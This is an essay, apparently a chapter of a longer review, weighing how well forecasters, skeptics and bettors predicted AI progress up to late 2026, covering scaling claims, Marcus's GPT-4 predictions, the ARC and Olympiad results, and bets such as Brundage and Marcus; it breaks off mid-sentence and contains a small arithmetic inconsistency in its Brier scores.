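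The other difficulty is that a job is more than a list of tasks. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that even the "straightforward" parts of research require reasoning in new situations, which is close to Chollet's point about skill and intelligence. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that models improve fastest where a computer can check their work, as in coding. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. He cites an Anthropic test in which AI judges compared research directions proposed by the company's Claude Mythos model with those its researchers had chosen. The judges rated the model's direction better 64% of the time when the researchers thought they had chosen badly, and 20% of the time when the researchers thought they had chosen well.

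Progress on the coding part of the job has been fast. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and its success rate on harder open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. He notes that coding is only one part of AI research and takes up less of the staff's time as models take it over. But he considers the evidence consistent with AI greatly speeding up its own development in 2027 or 2028, though not conclusive, so Aschenbrenner's conclusion may hold up better than his argument for it.

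Aschenbrenner also expected automated AI researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He acknowledged that they would compete for a limited supply of chips to run experiments on. Wiblin considers this bottleneck serious, and notes that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress.

### What insiders could see

Amodei and Altman gave longer or vaguer timelines than Aschenbrenner. In 2023 Amodei thought a model might, within two or three years, pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He expected models to take over AI research or seriously change the economy at separate and possibly later points. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days". That is five and a half years if it means 2,000 days and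 almost fourteen if it means 5,000 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*).

Altman and Amodei both had information the public lacked. At a summit in November 2023, Altman said he had been in the room for four breakthroughs at OpenAI, the latest "in the last couple of weeks", according to Simia's *Sam Altman and the veil of ignorance*. Amodei told Patel there were many ways around the data shortage, but that he shouldn't go into the details. Anthropic had "compute multipliers", design changes that made training more efficient, and let only a few employees know about each one. Amodei expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold.

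Inside knowledge gives an advantage in forecasting a laboratory's next model, which may have been in testing for months. It helps much less with a model five years away, which doesn't exist yet. Aschenbrenner claimed that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. But he also wrote that his essay was based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", so outsiders could have made the same calculations. Insiders were mainly more willing to trust the results, because they had seen earlier trends continue.

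Insiders' experience didn't make them reliable about details. Amodei admitted that after GPT-3 he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to scale up, and that scaling had then worked better than he expected. He also said he would turn to reinforcement learning if next-word training ever stopped producing better models.

The laboratories added reinforcement learning on a large scale before next-word training had stopped helping. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, and that reinforcement learning was now following the same kind of curve. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which Wiblin cites, shows steady progress from 2022 to 2024 and progress two to three times faster since September 2024, when the first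 reasoning model appeared. Extending the earlier trend would have given too low a forecast. This supports the boosters, but it also shows how flexible their claim was. The prediction that more computing power would keep helping could hold even if the training method changed, while the narrower prediction that bigger next-word predictors would keep improving might not.

### Cheap to copy, quick to spread

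The economic argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, that is useful in most industries. Electricity needed power stations, wires and rebuilt factories, whereas a language model runs in data centres and reaches anyone with a phone, and users can instruct it in ordinary language. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, according to Outlook Business' *AI Usage Cost Falls 10x Every 12 Months*.

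Boosters also expected falling prices to speed up progress. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year. Together, these claims imply that each step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, but a customer with a fixed budget can still move up one step a year. By comparison, under Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, computing gets about 1.6 times cheaper each year.

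The price of using AI models was falling quickly, but the exact rate is uncertain. Willison quotes Altman's claim that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Aschenbrenner put the fall between those two models at sixfold for input and fourfold for output. He got 85-fold and 57-fold only by comparing GPT-4 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that he rated between slightly below GPT-4 and equal to it.

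Individuals can take up a low-priced tool quickly because they need nobody's permission. Companies have to change how they work, and boosters disagreed about how much this would slow adoption. Aschenbrenner expected early models to need a lot of tedious integration, but a later "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company like a new employee, to need very little. He therefore expected the economic gains to arrive late and suddenly. In 2026, Patel made a similar argument to Amodei, saying that an AI should be easier to take on than a person because it can read a company's files in minutes. Amodei answered that large companies still had to get legal approval and set security permissions. He said they were adopting Anthropic's coding tool faster than they usually adopt new technology, but many months after small startups.

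Altman conceded more, saying at Stanford that he could imagine AI with PhD-level ability in every field and no detectable change in global economic growth for years. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how institutions slow a technology, though they expect the delay to last decades.

### Forecasts from people with something to sell

All three men stood to gain if others believed them. OpenAI was losing money, and Altman told the Stanford audience that he didn't care whether it burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it eventually created more value than that and could pay its bills. Anthropic was raising money from Amazon in 2023. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna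 object more generally in *The AI Con* (2025), quoted by Voices of VR. They call AI "a marketing term" that people use when they stand to profit from convincing others that their technology is like a human being.

A forecaster's interest in having a prediction believed is a reason to give it less weight, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI will progress quickly. A neutral expert predicts rapid progress 90% of the time when it is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. Hearing that prediction from the expert should raise your estimate to 90%. An executive who is raising money might make the same prediction 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Hearing it from the executive should still raise your estimate, but only to 60%.

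Readers can also check some of the executives' arguments without trusting them, for example by examining the scaling curves or adding up Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude. They can't do the same for Altman's four breakthroughs, so his interest in the outcome matters much more there. Statements that could put off investors, such as Altman's remark about economic growth and Amodei's about bending curves, deserve extra weight.

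Amodei also seems to have held this belief before he began raising money for Anthropic. He told Fortune (2023) that the group who left OpenAI to found the company already believed there was "almost no end" to the gains from more computing power. This makes it less likely that he invented the forecast to raise funds, but it points to a selection effect. People who doubted scaling were unlikely to start companies that depended on it, so the heads of AI laboratories would mostly have been believers whatever the evidence showed.

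## What skeptics said the models could not do

Some skeptics went beyond general doubts about whether language models understand and named particular things the models would get wrong. Outsiders can test such claims. Some of the claims need more than one verdict, because the models have changed a great deal and a claim can be right about GPT-4 but wrong about its successors.

### Seven predictions about GPT-4

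On 25 December 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus (2022) made seven "dark predictions" about the model in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He knew several people who had tried it, and he guaranteed that it would blow minds. But he had heard that its design was essentially the same as GPT-3's, so he expected the old weaknesses to remain.

| Marcus's prediction | GPT-4 in 2023 | The best models of late 2026 |
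|---|---|---|
| It will make many stupid errors that are hard to foresee. | Right | Partly right. They make far fewer, but still fail some puzzles that people find easy. |
| Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable. | Right | Partly right. This is now wrong about mathematics. |
| It will hallucinate often, and users will easily induce it to. | Right | Partly right. Hallucination is rarer but persists. |
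| Developers will not be able to connect it reliably to other programs. | Right | Wrong |
| By itself it will not be AGI, drive a car reliably or beat Meta's Cicero program at the board game Diplomacy. | Right | Not checkable. People disagree about what counts as AGI. |
| It will not reliably follow a shared set of human values. | Right | Right |
| Scaling will help only up to a point, and within a decade the field will turn to combining LLMs with other techniques. | Open | Partly right. The turn came early, but not quite in the direction he expected. |

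OpenAI acknowledged at GPT-4's launch that the model hallucinated. In 2024 its successor, GPT-4o, solved only 12% of the AIME problems. Even with extra training and tools, GPT-4 completed only about 40% of METR's multi-step tasks, too few for a program that must work unattended. Marcus also said that GPT-4 would solve many items from older benchmarks but struggle with longer, more complicated problems. Its bar exam result and its record in mathematics both fit that prediction.

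All six predictions were correct, but they were fairly easy to get right. Each said that a flaw in existing models would persist in the next release, which was only months away. Words such as "significant" and "reliably" also leave room for argument about how many errors are enough to make a prediction correct.

Marcus's prediction about other programs has held up worst. In November 2026, Sutherland used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to compile a computer-checkable proof and run it through several separate checkers (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude was operating the kind of downstream software Marcus had in mind. Wiblin's figure that Claude wrote 80% of the code merged at Anthropic by mid-2026 also counts against the prediction.

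Marcus (2025) judged that the predictions "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the last prediction still pending. He also reissued the essay as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, in which nearly every sentence is the old one with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4". The forecast was harder to get right the second time because GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, after OpenAI had added reasoning to its models and developers had begun to build programming agents on language models.

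In August 2020, Marcus and Davis ran 157 common-sense tests on GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that later versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

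If a new model passes all 70 of the tests that GPT-3 failed, it may have learned common sense, or it may have learned only those 70 cases, which were by then on the internet. Only testing it on new examples of the same kind can show which, and few skeptics supplied them.

### An object on a moving table

LeCun gave the boldest example in an early 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. When someone pushes a table, an object sitting on it obviously moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

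His reason was that text contains only a tiny part of what people know about the world. Babies and cats learn how objects behave by watching them. He called the decades-long attempts to write down common sense as a list of facts "basically hopeless".

Yann LeCun predicted in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. He was wrong. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner listed this among the skeptics' failed predictions and wrote that GPT-4 handled such physical reasoning easily a year later. The most likely explanation is that a fact can shape a lot of text that never states it. Stories about waiters with trays and removal vans with badly tied loads make sense only if things move with whatever carries them, so learning that rule helps a model predict the next word in those stories.

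LeCun's exact example is no longer a good test, because his explanation of it is now text on the internet. A better test would vary the situation, for instance by jerking the table so hard that the object stays behind. GPT-4 could also take images as input, so it isn't a pure case of learning from text.

LeCun's wider claim, that a machine cannot get a cat's grasp of the physical world from text alone, is still unsettled, but he was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. He told Fridman that basic physics was the most urgent problem, and that whatever separates people from other animals, which many take to be language and logical reasoning, was "number 634" on the list. AI systems have since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, while no robot can get around a house as well as a cat.

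### Trick questions for GPT-3

In a 2022 article in The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist described asking GPT-3 absurd questions with his colleague David Bender. GPT-3 answered that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into infinitely many parts. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

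*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a forum post, reported that GPT-3 behaved differently when the prompt told it to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real". One reader compared its original answers to those of a student who doesn't understand an exam question but assumes the teacher wants an answer.

The fix became less convincing when another reader found that GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" to a sensible question, who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. It seemed to give that reply to any question it couldn't answer, whether or not the question was nonsense.

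A third reader argued that the instruction made the test much easier. People rarely ask nonsense questions, so a model should start out thinking that any given question is very unlikely to be one, perhaps 1 in 10,000. Telling it to expect nonsense might raise that to 1 in 3. The evidence in the question then has to do the rest:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

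An 80% probability that a question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1. If the model starts at a probability of 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, it needs evidence that is 8 times likelier to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, the evidence has to be about 40,000 times likelier. A superficial clue, such as "prime number" and "President Obama" in the same sentence, might provide a factor of 8. A factor of 40,000 probably requires information about what a country is and how big bridges are.

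Readers of the post reported that ChatGPT answered Hofstadter's questions correctly without that instruction, which answers most of this objection. His questions therefore exposed a weakness of GPT-3 as people normally used it, but that weakness was gone by the end of the year.

Hofstadter allowed that networks combined with vision, hearing and physical action might one day recognise absurd questions. His only forecast was that machines were at least decades away from knowing themselves as well as people do, and he asked readers not to hold him to it. That forecast cannot be checked, because there is no agreed test for such self-knowledge. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he later said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

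### The ARC puzzles

In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked Chollet what it would mean if the biggest model a year later scored 80% on his puzzles. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would do so, and that a high score would mean little if the developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles.

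Chollet knew of one such case, in which Jack Cole had reached 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters after training it on millions of generated puzzles. Cole also trained the model a little further on each test puzzle before it answered, and Chollet said that without this step such models got 1% or 2%. He took this as support for his view that ordinary LLMs cannot learn while they work on a problem.

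The scores now available separate the effect of size from the effect of other changes, although the sets of puzzles differ slightly:

| System | Main difference from earlier LLMs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | Much larger | About 10% |
| Cole's model | Extra training on each test puzzle | 35% |
| o3, cheaper setting | Reasoning before it answers | 75.7% |
| o3, expensive setting | The same, with about 172 times the computing power | 87.5% |
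| Average person | | About 85% |

If o3 counts as an LLM, Chollet's forecast was wrong, since a model passed 80% in six months instead of a year. OpenAI trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, but there are only hundreds of them, so the objection about millions of similar puzzles doesn't apply. He was right that making models larger would not be enough, as GPT-4.5's score shows.

People are again far ahead of AI models on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest set of puzzle games, but their lead on the first version disappeared quickly.

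### Gates on GPT-5

In October 2023 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt, speaking of OpenAI's GPT models, "We have reached a plateau", according to the translation in BizPac Review's *Bill Gates predicts generative AI likely won't increase skills anymore* (2023). Das (2023) covered the remark on 26 October in *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI’s GPT-5 won’t be much better*.

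Gates was comparing GPT-5's expected improvement with the "incredible" jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. He admitted that he could be wrong, because many good people at OpenAI expected GPT-5 to be significantly better. Earlier that year, he told Forbes he had doubted that models without explicit symbolic logic would scale, until OpenAI persuaded him.

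He was wrong about the plateau. Less than eleven months later, o1 solved about six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, and GPT-5 could also reason before answering. A defender could still say that these improvements were smaller than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, since there is no agreed scale for comparing them.

His suspicion about the method was better founded. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that AI companies saw diminishing gains from enlarging their models after GPT-4, so they turned to further training of existing models. Newport thought the new gains were much narrower than the old ones. This was a reasonable worry in 2025, and mathematics is the best place to test it.

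### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest record because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, and open problems have no published answers for a model to memorise. In 2022 Marcus listed mathematical reasoning among the things that would remain unreliable.

Of the tasks skeptics said models could not do, models first succeeded at competition exams. In the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, contestants write out full arguments for six very hard problems worth seven points each. About 8% of them win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score, after people translated the questions into a formal language.

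A year later a version of Google's Gemini, a reasoning model working in ordinary language, reached gold with 35 points. A model from OpenAI got the same score, and both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, Google's developers used new reinforcement learning methods, a collection of worked solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad questions.

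An Olympiad problem is known to have a short solution, because somebody found one before setting it. Research problems come with no such assurance, and AI reached them in 2026. In Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the sequence takes exactly six months:

- In May, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams calls it the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM had resolved.
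- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.
- In October, OpenAI released what Williams counts as 706 significant results at once. Mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".
- On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

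The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. It says where the zeta function can equal zero, and this determines how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two tools had confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several checkers in different programming languages had accepted every step. No person could read all the code, but people only need to read the statement, because the checkers verify the rest.

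The result surprised people who followed the field. Williams writes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Newport's worry about narrow gains looks weaker after this, at least in mathematics. Williams says the skill may not carry over to everyday life, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

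The proof was also a joint effort. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof doesn't yet explain much about why the hypothesis is true, and Chomsky would recognise the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". But Marcus's prediction was about reliability, and it was right about GPT-4 but is wrong about the models of 2026.

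### Refuted or bypassed

Skeptics can reply that they were criticizing different systems from the ones that passed these tests. The plain LLM of 2022 was trained to predict text and answered immediately. Today's models are also trained with reinforcement learning, write thousands of tokens before they answer, and use tools such as Lean. On this view, developers worked around the limit that the skeptics had found, and nobody has shown that the limit never existed.

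The ARC scores are the best evidence for the reply, because size alone did so little for GPT-4.5. Newport's account of diminishing gains also supports it. The forum summary *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* describes a talk in which Chollet went further, attributing LLMs' apparent progress in their weak areas to brittle fixes by human annotators. Such fixes could explain why a chatbot stops falling for a famous trick question, but not the unit distance result or the Riemann proof, because no annotator knew the answer.

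How well the reply works depends on what each skeptic said, and it doesn't help LeCun. He said that a machine trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but GPT-4 could answer that kind of question before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. The reply also doesn't defend his argument that errors accumulate in long answers, because he was describing systems that write one token at a time, as reasoning models still do.

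Chollet has a much better claim to having been right. He had said that models lacked the ability to adapt while answering, and they improved sharply once developers gave them something like it, though this happened sooner than he expected.

Marcus predicted that progress would come from systems with explicit knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning, and his record is mixed. DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 fitted that description fairly well, but the gold-medal models of 2025 did not use the formal language. The Riemann proof then used symbolic tools again. Claude helped find the argument, Lean checked it by fixed rules, and it built on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people had written out formally. This is the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted, except that the learned part does most of the reasoning and the symbolic part mainly checks it.

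Even where the reply succeeds, it defends only a claim about one method. Most people who listened to the skeptics, such as a teacher or an investor in 2023, wanted to know what AI would be able to do in three years, however developers achieved it. Someone who heard that LLMs could not reason reliably, and concluded that no AI product would do so by 2026, made a bad forecast from a partly true premise. Developers could change the method, and they had good reason to as soon as the old one stopped improving.

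## Bets on AI progress and how they were settled

Bets leave less room for argument than most predictions because both sides agree beforehand on the event, the deadline and often a judge. The stakes also imply a minimum confidence for each side, since a bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above the break-even point. This table lists the main bets of 2022 to 2024, with the break-even point for the side that expected faster progress.

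| Expected faster progress | Expected slower progress | Date | Stakes (faster side first) | Break-even | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | February 2022 | Reputation only | None | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |
| Tomás B. | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | April 2022 | $500 to $500 | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Nathan Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu | April 2022 | $1,500 to $500 | 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
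| Scott Alexander | Vitor | June 2022 | $100 to $100 | 50% | Alexander won in 2025 |
| Barnett | Bryan Caplan | January 2023 | $500 to $500 | 50% | Runs until January 2029 |
| Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | December 2024 | $20,000 to $2,000 | 91% | Runs until the end of 2027 |

### Olympiad gold

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about how AI progress would go and found few concrete events on which they disagreed. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, February 2022) records their odds. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

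The stake was credibility, and Christiano used their two probabilities to calculate how much each man could gain. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI won, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI won, the ratio would be 92 / 84, and Christiano would gain only about 10%. Christiano later moved this rule to a footnote because neither man had thought about the question for long.

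Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", which might have allowed a late attempt on problems that were already public. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would count only a system that its developers had finalized before the 2025 contest and that worked within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours a day. The ambiguity did not affect the outcome, because Google and OpenAI reached gold that July. The market resolved in December after Christiano confirmed the result.

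Yudkowsky won because his 16% forecast was closer to the outcome than Christiano's 8%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.71 and 0.85, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Christiano did better on a second question, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the contest. Both models failed the sixth problem, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates as much harder than anything an AI had solved by then.

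### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a forum post put more than a 30% chance on AI systems becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds. They also offered the same bet with a 2030 deadline, at three to one in their favour. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had missed:

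| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| A model scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam | Guessing already earns 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years. |
| A laboratory trains one model with over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of rented hardware | Computing power was doubling every six months, which was fast enough to get there. |
| A model scores over 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed no real insight. |
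| A model solves over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests. |
| An AI wins Olympiad gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty. |
| A robot washes, unloads and stacks dishes at nearly human speed | He still thought this one was a good bet. |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over that distance in a lifetime. |

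Readers of the offer objected that it didn't test the claim it was answering. Anyone taking the 2030 bet would risk $3 to win $1, so they had to be 75% sure that at least two of the events would happen. The forum post's estimate was only 30%, though for a much more drastic outcome, so someone could believe the post and still reasonably refuse the bet. Others pointed out that the winnings would be worthless if AI caused a catastrophe, and that even in a good outcome $1,500 would be tied up for nearly eight years to earn $500, a return of under 4% a year. Caplan and Yudkowsky had avoided the catastrophe problem in an earlier bet on whether the world would end by 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him the winnings if the world hasn't ended by then.

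Only two people took Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

He began to doubt the 2026 bet too when Google's model reached 50% on MATH. He downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found many that an ordinary calculator program could solve. He also learned that the previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was old by then. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

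Both men conceded earlier than they had to. GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, but the terms required over 80% in each of its 57 subjects. They would have lost later anyway, because the best MATH scores passed 90% in 2024 and AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

Barnett wrote that he was "quite shocked" by his own reasoning, because extending the trends known in 2022 would have shown that he was likely to lose. He had mostly misjudged the tests, and he changed his mind less about what AI would do to the world. After conceding, he said he had moved his median date for AI doing very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, allowing for delays from regulation, war or other setbacks.

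### Five pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and a lipstick, but might put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 made these mistakes because it had no internal model of the world, and that fixing them was as hard as building a human-level AI.

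In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander describes his $100 bet on five image prompts. One asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the bird is holding a key. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced an image that was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

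Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory, crediting Google's Imagen with the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. Some readers thought he had judged the images too generously, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to assess them. Most accepted the cat in a top hat. They split five to five on the llama, whose "bell" looked more like a globe on its rump, and none thought the robot farmer looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander agreed to wait.

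Forecasters made the same mistake as Alexander. On the Metaculus forecasting question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, during 2023. When Chen checked in January 2024, the best model got two of the five prompts right. Alexander thought a newer version of Imagen got three right that December, but nobody was available to confirm it. On the agreed day in 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won.

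Alexander therefore won the bet, but only because the deadline was three years away. He was right about the kind of fix that was needed, but he had originally expected it within a few months, and it came more than two years later than that.

Marcus accepted the result but rejected Alexander's conclusion. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene with a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had reported a similar failure on a much longer prompt about a fox. Memorising the prompts cannot fully explain the improvement, because GPT-4o correctly drew another scene Marcus made up, with a scientist, a blue frisbee and a red basketball. The models had become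 much better at combining objects but still failed when a scene had enough unusual parts. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and invited Alexander to bet on it.

### Caplan's midterms

By January 2023 Barnett expected to lose his own bet against fast AI progress, and he bet in favour of it against Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!* Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

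Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan will grade its answers as he grades his students'. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. He paid his $500 in advance, and he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or grade is unfair.

Within three months a reader had given the original midterm to GPT-4. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Its worst answer, which got 3 points out of 10, was to a basic supply-and-demand question about whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages. Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had got into the training data. He then tried a midterm that GPT-4 could not have seen, and reported in *GPT-4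 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90.

Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he did not concede after the first of these results because he thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. He had expected a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of five or more is 7/64, or 11%. His forecast therefore implied that he was close to 90% sure of winning, but from the stakes alone, a reader could infer only that he thought his chance was at least 50%.

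Caplan's rule had served him well until then. He had made more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades without losing one, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024). But as a reader of his blog pointed out, a person who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right about 95% of the time and will miss every technology that matters. Starting from the base rate was reasonable, but Caplan gave too little weight to how quickly AI was improving, which he could have checked by comparing ChatGPT with earlier models.

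### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, latterly as an adviser on its readiness for AGI, and left in October 2024. On 30 December that year Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even at

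20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 90.9%

Marcus breaks even at a probability of 9.1%, but the two men warned readers not to infer his real confidence from the odds. They also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so each is risking only the right to choose where the money goes. This makes losing less painful, though the ratio is still ten to one.

Brundage needs AI to complete at least eight of the ten tasks, one of which is writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance on each for him to have a 91% chance of winning. A model that is good at one task will probably be good at others, but that helps Brundage only if AI progress in general is fast. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, which made his expected loss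 about $16,000.

A panel of judges will decide the bet and may take months over it. They will ask whether a task is feasible for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and they can reject a set of ten unrelated systems. Until they rule, the standing of each task is a matter of estimate:

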